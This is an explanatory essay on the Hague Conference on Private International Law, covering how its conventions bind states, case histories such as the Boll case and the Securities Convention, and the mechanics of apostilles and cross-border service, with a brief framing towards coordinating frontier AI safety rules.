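# Hague Conference conventions and what they suggest for coordinating frontier AI safety rules

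## What the Hague Conference does and how its treaties come to bind states

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) is an intergovernmental organisation that has drafted treaties on cross-border legal matters since 1893. Its treaties cover the sending of court papers, the return of abducted children, adoption, contracts and the enforcement of judgments, among other things. Private international law is the set of rules for deciding which country's courts hear a cross-border dispute, which law applies, and whether a foreign decision is recognised. Despite the name, most of these rules are national, so Brazil's can differ from those of the Netherlands.

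### One broken machine, three questions

In a hypothetical case, a company in Rotterdam sells a packaging machine to a food producer in São Paulo. The machine keeps breaking down and the producer wants its money back, but the contract doesn't say where to litigate or which country's law applies.

The producer would rather sue at home, and the seller would rather defend itself in Rotterdam. Brazil and the Netherlands each have their own rules on whether their courts may take the case, so courts in both countries could accept it. Two lawsuits over one machine would then run at the same time and might end in opposite results.

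If the court in São Paulo goes ahead, it must decide which law to apply. That may not be Brazilian law, because every legal system has rules that sometimes require its own judges to apply foreign law. The outcome can depend on this choice. For example, if one country gave buyers two years to complain of a defect and the other gave six months, a buyer who complained after ten months would win only under the first country's law.

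Suppose the producer wins, and the Brazilian court orders the seller to pay €400,000. The seller has no property in Brazil, and Brazilian bailiffs cannot seize money from a bank account in Rotterdam. The producer therefore needs a Dutch court to recognise the judgment (treat it as valid) and enforce it (use Dutch procedures to collect the debt). The HCCH's 2019 Judgments Convention covers this and binds the Netherlands, but Brazil has not joined it, so the Dutch court applies Dutch national rules. Some countries require reciprocity, which means that a state gives a benefit to another state's courts, citizens or decisions only if that state gives the same in return. If recognition fails, the producer may have to start the case again from the beginning.

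Officials in the two countries also need to help each other with routine tasks, such as delivering the claim to the seller in a form that both legal systems accept. An HCCH treaty does apply here, since Brazil and the Netherlands have both joined the 1965 Service Convention. The Brazilian side can send the papers to the Dutch Central Authority, the office that a party to the treaty names to receive and act on requests from the other parties. HCCH's *Annual Report 2025* lists the same gaps that the organisation exists to fill: jurisdiction, applicable law, recognition and enforcement, and cooperation between authorities.

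Most of the HCCH's work is minimal harmonisation, in which states agree only on the few common rules that cooperation needs and leave the rest of national law unchanged. In this example, Brazil and the Netherlands do not need to agree on what a seller owes for a defective machine.

### The organisation

The Dutch jurist Tobias Asser led the effort to hold the first conference in The Hague in 1893, to which 13 European states sent delegates. For six decades the Conference was only a series of diplomatic meetings. It became a standing organisation on 15 July 1955, when its founding treaty entered into force. The member list in HCCH's *Statute of the Hague Conference on Private International Law* shows that date for nine states, all in Western Europe. The United States joined in 1964, China in 1987 and the European Union, as a member in its own right, in 2007. Three more states joined during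 2026, the last of them Qatar on 17 September, which HCCH (2026) counted as the 95th member.

Europe still dominates the HCCH's membership. *Facts & Figures* (Bernasconi, 2026), a presentation that the Secretary General gave to members in March, puts membership at 94% of the states in Europe and 17% of those in Africa. But a state can join an HCCH treaty without joining the HCCH, and dozens have. By the autumn, 160 states and other parties either were members or had signed or joined at least one treaty, according to the HCCH's monthly updates on Conflict of Laws (2026), a scholarly blog.

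Article 1 of the Statute gives the HCCH its mandate, "the progressive unification of the rules of private international law". These rules cover courts, applicable law and foreign decisions, while each state keeps its own law of sale and family law. "Progressive" means one treaty at a time, with each state free to stay out of any of them. The HCCH also issues some non-binding texts for legislators and judges to draw on, the first being its 2015 principles on choice of law in commercial contracts.

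The Hague Conference is tiny for an organisation with this reach. Its secretariat, the Permanent Bureau, had 35 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €5.5 million for the financial year 2025–26. The Conference has no court and cannot penalise anyone; national judges and officials apply its treaties. According to Bernasconi's figures, the staff spend 36% of their time supporting existing treaties, through handbooks, training and meetings of the officials who run them, and 16% drafting new rules.

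The officials and courts handle a large volume of documents and requests. In HCCH statistics from February 2026, states reported about 22.8 million apostilles, the standard certificates that make a public document from one country usable in another, and 80,596 requests for the service of documents. Both figures are undercounts because some states sent partial data. The totals were well above those in the previous round, but more states had responded, so the increase is poor evidence of growth.

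### From a text to an obligation

A new treaty begins with the Council on General Affairs and Policy, the yearly meeting at which HCCH members set the work programme. If members support a topic, an experts' group or working group studies it and may draft provisions. A diplomatic conference then negotiates and adopts the final text. This process can take many years. The Permanent Bureau worked on protection orders (court orders that keep a violent person away from a victim) from 2011 to 2018, and in March 2026 the Council set up a working group to study whether a treaty giving such orders effect abroad would be feasible.

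Adopting a convention does not by itself bind any state. The status page of HCCH's *Convention on the Service Abroad of Judicial and Extrajudicial Documents*, the treaty under which the Brazilian claim would be sent to Rotterdam, shows the steps that follow. The negotiators concluded the text on 15 November 1965, and Finland, West Germany, the Netherlands and the United States signed it the same day. A signature records that a government accepts the wording and may go on to join. To be bound by the rules, a state that has signed must ratify the treaty by depositing a formal document of consent with its keeper, or depositary, which for HCCH treaties is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States ratified in August 1967 and the United Kingdom that November. Egypt made the third and last deposit the treaty needed on 12 December 1968. Sixty days later, on 10 February 1969, the Service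 Convention entered into force among those three countries.

Other states joined at different times. West Germany signed on the first day and ratified in 1979. States that had never signed joined by accession, which has the same effect as ratification but requires no prior signature. China acceded in 1991, India in 2006 and Singapore in 2023. Czechia and Slovakia took over Czechoslovakia's commitments when that country split up.

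Some states sign conventions without ratifying them. The United States signed the 1985 Trusts Convention in 1988 and still has not ratified it. It has also signed but not ratified the 2019 Judgments Convention.

In HCCH statistics, a "contracting party" is any state, or bloc such as the EU, that has deposited its consent, even if the treaty has not yet entered into force for it. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, the entry for the 2019 treaty in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists a gap of a year or slightly more between deposit and entry into force for every party. Kosovo deposited its ratification on 30 November 2026, so it already counts as a contracting party although the treaty does not yet apply to it.

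Under some HCCH conventions, a state that accedes has treaty relations only with those existing parties that accept it. Lawyers call this bilateralisation, a design in which a treaty with many parties operates only between pairs that have accepted, or not refused, each other.

### Declarations, and the EU as a single party

A declaration is a formal statement by which a party turns an optional part of a treaty on or off for itself. An opt-in rule applies only if a party chooses it. For example, the Trusts Convention lets a party extend the treaty to trusts created by judges, and the United Kingdom, Cyprus and Monaco have done so. An opt-out lets a party refuse a rule that would otherwise apply. When Andorra joined the 2019 Judgments Convention, it declared that it would not enforce foreign judgments about commercial leases of property in its territory. Declarations can also settle where a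 treaty applies. The United Kingdom first applied the same convention to England and Wales, then added Scotland and Northern Ireland, and later Gibraltar.

The Service Convention's status page lists at least one declaration, reservation (a statement that excludes or changes a rule for one party) or notification for 72 of the 84 parties. The parties therefore share a core set of rules, but some of their obligations to each other vary from one pair of countries to the next.

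The EU also complicates the counting, because on some subjects its member states have given it the power to make treaties and it joins on their behalf. When it acceded to the 2019 Judgments Convention on 29 August 2022, it declared that its member states would not sign or ratify the treaty and that its own accession would bind them. That accession brought in 26 states, all the members except Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU law in this field.

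### Twelve conventions compared

The table lists twelve of the HCCH's conventions, with the date of each party count. The last column shows the time from each convention's conclusion to its first entry into force.

| Convention | Subject | Contracting parties | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostille (1961) | One certificate for public documents used abroad | 129 (Dec 2025) | 3.3 |
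| Service (1965) | Delivering court papers abroad | 84 (July 2026) | 3.2 |
| Evidence (1970) | Obtaining evidence abroad | 69 (Dec 2025) | 2.6 |
| Judgments (1971) | Enforcing foreign judgments | 5 (undated) | 8.5 |
| Child Abduction (1980) | Prompt return of abducted children | 103 (Dec 2025) | 3.1 |
| Trusts (1985) | Law governing trusts, and their recognition | 14 (June 2026) | 6.5 |
| Sales (1986) | Law governing international sales of goods | 2 (June 2026) | Not in force after 40 |
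| Adoption (1993) | Safeguards in adoption between countries | 107 (Dec 2025) | 1.9 |
| Choice of Court (2005) | Honouring contract clauses that name a court | 40: 39 states and the EU (Nov 2026) | 10.3 |
| Securities (2006) | Law governing securities held through intermediaries | 3 (last change Dec 2016) | 10.7 |
| Child Support (2007) | Recovering maintenance payments across borders | 57: 56 states and the EU (Sept 2026) | 5.1 |
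| Judgments (2019) | Enforcing foreign judgments | 34: 33 states and the EU (Nov 2026) | 4.2 |

Four of these treaties have more than 80 parties, and four have fewer than 15. Only Argentina and Moldova have joined the 1986 Sales Convention, too few to bring it into force.

The last column is a weak guide to how many states will join a treaty. The time to entry into force depends on how many deposits the treaty requires, and HCCH treaties tend to require very few. The Securities Convention is in force with three parties. The 2019 Judgments Convention entered into force sooner than the Trusts Convention because it needed only two deposits, and the EU and Ukraine made theirs on the same day. A short wait means that a few governments were keen, but many others may not follow.

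Bernasconi counts 1,042 ratifications of and accessions to HCCH conventions by March 2026, and estimates that the same network would otherwise have taken 33,811 bilateral agreements. A treaty with *n* parties connects *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of them, so the Service Convention, with 84 parties, replaces 84 × 83 / 2 = 3,486 bilateral agreements. Such figures are an upper limit on the number of working relationships, because some of the treaties operate only between parties that have accepted each other. They still help show why governments use multilateral treaties, since a single ratification or accession can link a state to every existing party.

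Seven years after its conclusion, the 2019 Judgments Convention is not yet widely ratified. It has 34 parties, about half as many as the Evidence Convention has gathered in more than fifty years. The status page for HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* listed 33 before Kosovo joined, and 26 of those were states that came in through the EU. Subtracting them, as before, leaves eight deposits, from the EU, Ukraine, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Albania, Montenegro, Andorra and Kosovo. Only Uruguay is outside Europe. Since EU law already governs the movement of judgments inside the EU, the treaty matters only between those eight, which makes at most 28 pairs, compared with 561 for 34 separate parties. Costa Rica, Israel, North Macedonia, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, and China has not signed.

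Several governments now legally require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, limit, report or disclose severe risks, and these duties differ by jurisdiction. The Hague Conference (HCCH) has worked for more than a century with states that wanted their authorities to cooperate while each kept its own law. Some of its treaties spread and others failed, and both offer lessons. Applying them to AI safety is an inference, and a loose one in places, because the treaties mostly serve private people and firms in dispute, whereas AI safety duties are owed to the public authorities that impose them.

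## Treaties that fixed which country's law applies, 1902 to 2006

The first Hague treaties mostly set out which country's law a court should apply to a family with ties to more than one country. Lawyers call these choice-of-law treaties. The HCCH kept drafting them for a century, covering sales, products, trusts and shares, but few attracted many parties.

### Nationality as the test

Three conventions of 12 June 1902 dealt with marriage, divorce and the guardianship of children. Two more, of 17 July 1905, dealt with the effects of marriage on spouses and their property, and with adults who had lost their legal capacity. The conventions mainly applied the law of a person's nationality. For example, a Dutch child who lived in Sweden stayed under Dutch guardianship law.

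The idea came from the Italian jurist Pasquale Mancini. According to van Loon (1993), in *The Hague Conference*, a history by an official of its secretariat, Mancini thought a single family law for all nations was both unattainable and undesirable. He believed people would keep some of their freedom abroad if their national law still applied to them there. Asser argued on more practical grounds that conflicting laws created uncertainty and harmed individuals. He had wanted one code for all of private international law, but he met strong opposition and settled for separate treaties on narrow subjects.

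Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden all ratified the marriage convention on 1 June 1904. The list of parties in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Convention relating to the settlement of the conflict of the laws* shows that Italy, Switzerland, Portugal and Hungary followed by 1911. No country ratified the 1905 treaties until June 1912.

At first only states that had attended the conference could join. Basedow (2018) notes in *The Hague Conference and the Future of Private International Law* that protocols in the 1920s opened the treaties to others, but only Poland acceded. The treaties were also reciprocal, so a court had to follow them only when they pointed to the law of another party. Some countries went further. Sweden, for example, wrote the same principles into its own statutes in 1904 and 1912 and applied them to everyone.

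Within a decade, the marriage convention led to a dispute over German military law, which forbade some men to marry. Germany argued that the convention covered the ban. On that reading, a French registrar would have had to turn away a German because of German army rules. France formally withdrew from the convention in November 1913, and Belgium did so in October 1918. As van Loon points out, the convention had no general public-policy clause, which would have let a court refuse to apply a foreign law that offended the basic principles of its own legal system. Under the convention, some courts in the 1930s applied the Nuremberg Laws, Nazi Germany's ban on marriage between Jews and other Germans.

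The convention fixed the test for choosing which country's law applied, but not the content of those laws. A government that ratified it in 1904 accepted in advance whatever marriage laws its partners might pass later. Because the convention had no exception clause, the only sure remedy was to leave, and nine of the twelve parties eventually left. Germany was the latest, giving notice in October 2017 that took effect in June 2019. Italy, Portugal and Romania remain parties.

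### The Boll case

The guardianship convention ran into a different problem, which reached the International Court of Justice in the 1950s. Marie Elisabeth Boll was a Dutch girl living in Sweden with her Dutch father. Her mother died in December 1953. In April 1954 the Swedish authorities, believing that her father was not caring for her properly, placed her under "protective upbringing", a public measure under a 1924 Swedish child-protection law.

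Meanwhile, Dutch courts set up a guardianship under Dutch law. With the father's consent, a court in Dordrecht replaced him with a female guardian in August 1954 and ordered that the child go to her. Sweden kept the girl where she was, and its Supreme Administrative Court upheld the measure in February 1956. The Netherlands then sued Sweden. The 1902 treaty put guardianship, including authority over the child's person, under the child's national law, so the Dutch government argued that Sweden could not block the guardian's right to custody.

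The International Court of Justice rejected the claim by twelve votes to four in *Application of the Convention of 1902 governing the Guardianship of Infants* (1958). The treaty settled which country's private law governed guardianship. The court reasoned that the Swedish statute was a different kind of law, whose main purpose was to protect society from the effects of bad upbringing. To do that, it had to cover every young person living in Sweden. Laws on compulsory schooling and children's health also apply to foreign children, and a foreign guardian cannot override them.

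The judges also noted that a Swedish court can apply Dutch guardianship law, but a Swedish welfare office can act only under Swedish law, and Dutch child-protection law has no force in Sweden. If the treaty had barred the Swedish measure, neither country's child-protection law would have covered the girl.

As a result, Sweden recognised the Dutch woman as the child's guardian, but she could not collect the child. The judges also avoided Sweden's argument that the treaty contained an unwritten public-policy exception. That question had already caused trouble with the marriage convention, and it remained unresolved.

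Sweden won the case on 28 November 1958 and denounced the guardianship convention the next day. The denunciation may have been a reaction to the case, but the schedule for withdrawals could also explain its timing. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Convention relating to the settlement of guardianship of minors* shows every withdrawal taking effect on 1 June of a year ending in 4 or 9, as do the records for the marriage and divorce treaties. Sweden's notice was in time for June 1959, and the next such date was in 1964. Sweden left the marriage convention on the same day, which also suggests wider dissatisfaction with the 1902 system.

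The HCCH responded with a new convention on the protection of minors in 1961. The convention relied mainly on the law of the child's habitual residence, roughly the place where the child actually lives, but let authorities from the child's country of nationality step in when the child's interests required it. Habitual residence has since replaced nationality in most of the HCCH's work. It changes when people move, and it usually points to the law that local officials already know.

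### Sales, products, agency and trusts

After the Second World War the drafters dropped reciprocity from choice-of-law treaties, so a modern treaty applies even when it points to the law of a country that has not joined. Basedow sees this as a convenience, since judges can use the treaty in every case instead of their old national rule. It also makes joining a larger step, because a government gives up its own rule for all countries, not only for its treaty partners. A government that likes the treaty's rule can also copy it into national law without joining.

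The drafters also learned to allow exceptions, and courts could now refuse a foreign law that was "manifestly" contrary to public policy. The 1955 convention on the law governing international sales of goods began to look dated because it had been drafted without considering consumers, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway asked for help. In 1980 the HCCH adopted a declaration that states party to the convention could apply special rules to consumer sales. Van Loon contrasts this with the Boll case, where the fix came too late.

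The 1973 Products Liability Convention departed from the old rule that the law of the place where a wrong occurs decides the claim. If a French tourist buys a faulty heater at home and it burns her on holiday in Spain, the claim may have little connection to Spanish law. Under the treaty, the applicable law therefore depends on a combination of links, such as the place of injury, the victim's habitual residence, the manufacturer's place of business and the place of purchase. In some cases the victim may choose between two laws. American legal thinking inspired much of this approach, but the United States never joined. In January 2018 the convention had eleven parties, all European. The EU adopted its own rules in the Rome II Regulation of 2007, which leaves the convention in place for member states that had already joined.

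In an agency relationship, one person acts for another in dealing with a third. The 1978 Agency Convention has separate rules for each relationship among the three. Its most contested provision concerned mandatory rules, which apply whatever law the parties have chosen. An export ban is one example. The provision let a judge give effect to the mandatory rules of any country closely connected with the case, even if neither the judge's own law nor the chosen law contained them. That is hard to accept for a state that wants its courts to apply predictable rules. European Community members disputed the same formula in their 1980 Rome Convention on contracts and accepted it only with a right to opt out. The Rome Convention covered many of the same issues as the Agency Convention, to which Pirrung (2012), in *Hague Conference on PIL*, counted four parties.

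The 1985 Trusts Convention faced a different difficulty, because most civil-law countries, whose law rests on codes, have no trusts. A trust is an arrangement in which one person, the trustee, owns property for the benefit of someone else. Common-law countries such as England have used trusts for centuries. The convention mainly gave the United Kingdom recognition abroad for its trusts, while Italy had to accept a form of ownership that Italian law did not contain. Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland joined, but most civil-law countries have stayed out. Competing rules do not explain their absence, since the EU's regulation on the law of contracts excludes trusts.

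The 1986 Sales Convention, meant to replace the 1955 treaty, never entered into force. The HCCH invited non-members to negotiate, and the debate over mandatory rules returned. This time the opponents won, and the final text let judges apply only their own country's mandatory rules. Joining would still have meant replacing a rule that many governments had only recently settled. European Community members had the Rome Convention, and they had already clashed with other HCCH members over whether the HCCH should deal with contracts at all. The 1980 United Nations sales convention, which more than 90 states have joined, was probably a greater obstacle. It harmonises the law of sale itself, so where it applies, a court seldom needs to decide which country's law governs the sale.

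The number of parties to these treaties understates their influence. Pirrung points out that national and regional lawmakers have adopted the rules of many Hague conventions without ratifying them. Sweden ratified the 1902 rules first and then extended them to non-parties. But copying a rule creates no treaty obligation to keep it. Each legislature can alter the rule when adopting it or repeal it later, so the laws of the countries that copied it may diverge again.

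### The Securities Convention

The most ambitious of these treaties dealt with the ownership of shares and bonds. Suppose a fund pledges shares in forty companies from twelve countries as security for its loans. It holds no paper certificates, and its name appears in no company's register. It has an account with a bank, which has an account with a larger bank, which has an account with a central depository. If the fund goes bankrupt and two lenders both claim the shares, a court must decide which country's law to use to rank their claims.

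Traditionally, a pledge of securities was governed by the law of the place where the securities were located. That meant the location of the certificate or, for registered shares, of the register or the company's incorporation. Under this rule, a lender would have to look through each layer of banks and satisfy the pledge rules of up to twelve countries, for a portfolio that might change by the hour. Bernasconi (2007), an HCCH official who had worked on the treaty and argued for it, describes these problems in *The Hague Convention of 5 July 2006*.

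The negotiators first considered applying the law of the place where the fund's own bank keeps the account. That would have put the whole portfolio under one law, but they could not find a reliable way to say where an account is. James Steven Rogers, an American law professor whom Bernasconi quotes, objected that "an account does not have a location." A bank may open it in one city, service it from a second and outsource the records to a third.

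Article 4 of the treaty therefore uses the law that the account holder and the bank expressly name in their agreement. If they name one law for the whole agreement, it also governs the ownership questions, unless they expressly pick a separate law for those. The choice is valid only if, when they make the agreement, the bank has an office in the chosen country that handles securities accounts. That office need not handle this particular account, but a call centre or a computer site is not enough by itself. The chosen law also binds people outside the agreement, such as a rival lender.

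Delegates from 31 HCCH member states and two other countries wrote the Hague Securities Convention in thirty months, which is very fast for a Hague treaty, and adopted it unanimously in December 2002. It is dated 5 July 2006 because the HCCH then dated its conventions by their first signature, and Switzerland and the United States signed that day.

The EU's 2002 directive on financial collateral, adopted six months before the treaty text, conflicts with the treaty by applying the law of the country where the account is maintained. An older directive on settlement systems uses a similar test. The European Commission still proposed in December 2003 that the Community sign the treaty. In an April 2004 paper, which Bernasconi quotes, it committed to bringing both directives into line with the treaty's rule.

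The European Central Bank and the European Banking Federation feared for the stability of settlement systems, the institutions through which banks exchange securities for money. They worried that if one system agreed to different laws with different participants, a default could lead to disputes under several laws at once. Bernasconi replied that no system would do this because it would complicate operations, few participants had the bargaining power to demand it, and a European system would risk its official status under EU law. These predictions are plausible, but they imply that the treaty itself would allow the practice, and the last one relies on EU rules to limit a risk that the treaty would create.

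Others objected that New York law would spread through European markets and favour American banks. Bernasconi answered that a European investor could already get the same result by opening an account at a bank's New York office. The objection had some basis, though, because under the treaty New York law could apply without the investor moving the account there, as long as the bank had a suitable New York office.

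In July 2006 the Commission again recommended signing the Hague Securities Convention, together with the EU's main trading partners. That December the European Parliament passed a resolution expressing "extreme concern" at parts of the text and calling for a study of its effects. The Commission withdrew its proposal in November 2008, according to Statewatch's *Rights in respect of securities held with an intermediary*. The EU has kept its test based on where an account is located, although that location is difficult to determine.

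Switzerland ratified the treaty in September 2009 and Mauritius a month later. It needed three parties, so it entered into force only on 1 April 2017, after the United States ratified in December 2016. The Swiss private international law statute now refers to the treaty for all such securities. In 2018 Basedow thought that Britain might join after leaving the EU and that competition might then push the EU to follow. Neither has joined. The treaty covers two large capital markets, Switzerland and the United States, but a lender who deals with a European bank still has to consider both the treaty's rule and the EU's.

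### Wills

One pure choice-of-law treaty did spread. The 1961 convention on the form of wills covers only formalities, such as whether a will needs witnesses or must be in the testator's own handwriting, and not who inherits. *Convention on the Conflicts of Laws*, a Hong Kong government memorandum, explains that a will is valid in form if it meets the law of the place where the testator made it, or the law of the testator's nationality, domicile or habitual residence. Those last three can be taken either when the will was made or at death. For land and buildings, the law of the place where they stand also counts.

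Suppose a Swedish woman living in Poland signs a will on a trip to Japan and later dies as a resident of Spain. A court in any country that has joined the treaty must accept the form of her will if it satisfies the law of any one of these four countries. The court need not decide which country's law is most appropriate.

The convention on the form of wills has 42 parties, and none has ever withdrawn. In 2018 Basedow counted 14 parties outside Europe, while the HCCH's other pure choice-of-law treaties had almost none. Some of that reach comes from British colonial rule. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Convention on the conflicts of laws* shows that the United Kingdom extended the treaty to dozens of its territories in the 1960s. Six of them (Antigua and Barbuda, Fiji, Grenada, Lesotho, Mauritius and Tonga) took it over at independence, while ten others let it lapse. But Japan, Australia,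 Israel and South Africa chose to join, as did many European states with very different laws of succession. Van Loon credits the treaty with a considerable drop in litigation over the form of wills.

A government gives up little by joining the convention on the form of wills. It can keep its own formalities for people who make wills under its law. It loses only the power to strike down a will that follows the formalities of another country connected to the will or its maker, and few governments want to defeat a dead person's wishes on a technicality. Governments with stronger concerns can keep a narrow exception. France, the Netherlands, Türkiye and others refuse oral wills by their own nationals except in unusual circumstances, and the United Kingdom decides by its own law where a testator had a domicile.

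Accepting any of several laws would not have saved the Securities Convention. That rule works when everyone prefers the same outcome, such as upholding a will. Two lenders who claim the same shares want opposite outcomes, and if each could win under a different law, the court would still have to choose between them.

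## Treaties on paperwork between courts: apostilles, service and evidence, 1961 to 1970

Between 1961 and 1970 the HCCH adopted three treaties that require officials in different countries to accept each other's documents, deliver each other's court papers and collect evidence for each other. Joining them requires much less of a state than joining a choice-of-law treaty, which meant replacing one of its own legal rules, because its courts go on applying the same law as before.

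### One certificate instead of a chain of stamps

An official who receives a foreign birth certificate or diploma usually cannot tell whether the signature is genuine. The traditional solution is legalisation, in which a consulate of the country where the document will be used certifies the signature, the signer's position and the seal. A consul does not know every registrar's signature either, so the document often needs stamps from its own country's authorities first. For example, before the Apostille Convention took effect in Canada in January 2024, a Canadian marrying in Spain might have taken her birth certificate to a Canadian government office, which vouched for the registrar, and then to a Spanish consulate, which vouched for the government office.

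The HCCH's *Convention Abolishing the Requirement of Legalisation for Foreign Public Documents* (1961) replaced the chain of legalisations with a single certificate, the apostille. Each party names the authorities that may issue apostilles, and every apostille follows the same model. The heading must be in French, so a clerk can recognise an apostille without being able to read the rest. The receiving country may not demand further proof of the signature, and it must stop its consulates from legalising documents that the treaty covers.

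Every issuing authority keeps a register of its apostilles and must check an entry for any interested person who asks, so an official who suspects a forgery can check directly with the issuer. According to HCCH, by the end of 2025, 59 parties issued electronic apostilles, ran electronic registers, or both. Some other parties still cannot accept electronic public documents under their own law.

An apostille certifies only the signature, the signer's capacity and the seal. A genuine apostille can be attached to a diploma with false grades, and the receiving authority still decides whether the diploma qualifies its holder for a job. The treaty covers documents from courts, administrative bodies and notaries. It excludes documents from consuls and administrative documents that deal directly with commercial or customs operations.

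### How newcomers join

The states that attended the 1960 session, and four others that the treaty names, could ratify the Apostille Convention without anyone's approval. Under Article 12, any other state may accede, and the existing parties then have six months to object. If a party objects, the treaty does not apply between it and the new state, but it takes effect between the new state and every party that did not object.

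Thailand became the 130th party to the Apostille Convention in June 2026. The HCCH status table lists many objections to new parties. India objected to China's accession in 2023, so Chinese and Indian documents still need legalisation in each other's country. Argentina and eleven European states objected to Bangladesh's accession, and Germany, Greece and Austria objected to Algeria's in 2026. The treaty does not operate between Kosovo and 31 other parties. Many of those 31 do not recognise Kosovo as a state, but Germany does, so politics cannot explain every objection.

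Few governments give reasons for objecting to another state's accession. Hungary did when it objected to Azerbaijan's in December 2004, saying that Azerbaijan had not named the authorities that would issue apostilles. Azerbaijan named two ministries, and Hungary withdrew its objection ten weeks later. Germany objected to Azerbaijan the same week as Hungary without giving a reason, and withdrew only in March 2026. All five states that objected to Albania had withdrawn by 2018, but Germany's 2005 objection to India still stands. The treaty does not require objectors to review their position, so an objection can last for decades.

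The deadline is strict. Portugal's objection to India arrived ten days late and had no legal effect.

The Service and Evidence Conventions have different rules for countries that join later. Under the Service Convention, an objection from any state that has already ratified blocks a newcomer's accession. According to HCCH, no country has used this veto, perhaps because a government with doubts about a newcomer would have to keep it out for everyone. The Evidence Convention applies between a newcomer and an existing party only once that party has accepted the accession, so it doesn't apply between them if the party does nothing. HCCH's *Conclusions & Recommendations* (2024), adopted at a meeting of officials and experts who work with the treaties, urged parties to consider every accession with a view to accepting it, which suggests that some parties don't act on them.

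### One request, step by step

In the hypothetical lawsuit over the packaging machine, the court in São Paulo has to notify the seller in Rotterdam. Under the Hague treaties of 1905 and 1954, court papers normally went through consuls. The 1965 Service Convention created a shorter route through a Central Authority in the receiving country.

The Brazilian side first fills in a compulsory model form, made up of a request, a blank certificate and a summary of the document. Brazilian law determines who may send it. In some countries a lawyer or a private process server may, but a litigant may not send it as a private person. The printed terms are in English or French, and the sender can fill in the blanks in either language or in the receiving country's language. The sender attaches the claim, with two copies if it is on paper, and needs no apostille. The sender must know the seller's address,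 since HCCH's treaty text excludes cases where it is unknown.

The Dutch Central Authority then checks the request. If something is missing, it must promptly explain the problem to the sender. The officials who met in 2024 recommended that an authority make this decision within 30 days.

The Central Authority can then deliver the papers by the method Dutch law prescribes for domestic lawsuits, or by a special method the sender has requested, unless Dutch law rules it out. It can also hand the papers to the seller, if the seller is willing to take them. A Central Authority may insist on a translation for the first two methods, but a voluntary handover does not require one. If the seller refuses the papers, the authority can still try formal service.

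Finally, the Dutch side completes the certificate on the back of the request and returns it directly to the sender. The certificate records the date, place and method of delivery and who received the papers, or explains why delivery failed. A completed certificate creates a presumption that the service was valid, according to HCCH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, so a judge in São Paulo does not need to study Dutch procedure.

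Under the Service Convention, the Netherlands may not charge for its own work in delivering documents, although it can recover a bailiff's fee. The convention sets no deadline for delivery. In 2024 officials welcomed reports that some countries complete requests in under three months, which implies that many take longer.

Each country organises its Central Authority as it likes. A federal state may have more than one, and an authority may contract work out to a private firm as long as the authority remains responsible. In Germany, the Central Authority can post documents itself, and otherwise a local court serves them. Under this treaty the Central Authority mainly receives requests and passes them on, while the Child Abduction Convention gives it a larger role.

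### When a state can say no

Under Article 13 of the Service Convention, a Central Authority may refuse a proper request only if it considers that compliance would infringe its country's sovereignty or security. It may not refuse merely because its own courts claim exclusive jurisdiction over the dispute, or because its law would not allow such a lawsuit. It must also give reasons for any refusal. The convention has no general public-policy exception like the one in the HCCH's choice-of-law treaties.

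States can accept this narrow ground for refusal because delivering a claim commits them to very little. The Service Convention does not oblige the Netherlands to recognise any resulting judgment, so a Dutch court can still refuse to do so.

Some disagreement is now about which cases the treaty covers. It applies to "civil or commercial matters" but does not define the term. Some parties exclude claims about what a state did in exercising its authority. Austria has entered a reservation requiring documents addressed to the Austrian state or its authorities to go through diplomatic channels.

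Article 10 offers three alternatives to the Central Authority. A litigant can send the papers abroad by post, a court officer can send them directly to an officer in the other country, or a litigant can approach such an officer directly. Each is allowed unless the receiving state objects, and Germany, Argentina, Austria and Azerbaijan have objected to all three. In many civil-law countries, serving court papers is an official act, and governments dislike foreign litigants doing it on their territory by post.

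More than 50 of the 84 parties have filed a statement about Article 10, according to the HCCH status table for July 2026. Some refuse outright, but the Marshall Islands object only to service by post, and Australia accepts it if the sender uses registered mail. Several other parties have adopted or revised such conditions in the past decade. In 2024 officials concluded that the postal option can include e-mail if the law of both countries permits it, but the sender must still know the defendant's physical address.

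Even if a state leaves these routes open, its courts may decide, when asked to enforce the judgment, that service by post was inadequate.

### Protecting a defendant who never appears

When the drafters met in 1964, France, the Netherlands, Greece, Belgium and Italy had versions of a procedure known as *notification au parquet*. A claimant deposited the papers with a local official, who was supposed to send them abroad. Critics said that officials who failed to send them faced no penalty. Time limits began to run as soon as the claimant deposited the papers, so a foreign company could lose a lawsuit it had never heard of.

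Article 15 of the Service Convention addresses this risk before judgment. If the defendant does not appear, the judge must wait for proof that the papers were served under the receiving country's law or actually delivered, early enough for the defendant to prepare a defence. Because an unresponsive foreign authority could then stall a case forever, a state may declare that its judges can rule without a certificate of service after at least six months, provided the claimant has made every reasonable effort to obtain one. In urgent cases, a judge can order protective measures at any time.

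Under Article 16, a judge may reopen the time for appealing a judgment if the defendant, through no fault of its own, did not learn of the case or the judgment in time and has a plausible defence. A contracting state can set a deadline for requesting this relief, but it must be at least one year after the judgment. The article does not cover judgments about personal status, such as a divorce.

### National law decides when the Service Convention applies

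These protections apply only when a document has to go abroad, and the Service Convention does not specify when that is. This omission was central to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Volkswagenwerk Aktiengesellschaft v. Schlunk* (1988). Herwig Schlunk's parents died in a car accident in 1983, and he sued in Illinois over alleged defects in their Volkswagen. To add the German parent company as a defendant, he served papers on its American subsidiary instead of sending them to Germany. Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent company's agent even though the parent company had never appointed it.

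Volkswagen argued that he should have used the treaty, and Germany filed a brief supporting the company. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for six justices, rejected the argument. She reasoned that "service" means a formal delivery that is legally sufficient to notify the defendant, and that since the treaty sets no standard for sufficiency, the law of the court hearing the case must supply one. Under Illinois law, service was complete once the subsidiary had the papers, so they did not have to be sent abroad.

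The drafting history helped her. In 1964 the Yugoslav delegate proposed saying explicitly that the requesting state's law decides the question, and the negotiators treated the addition as unnecessary. The official who reported on the draft admitted that this reading weakened the treaty's binding force, but saw no objective test to use instead.

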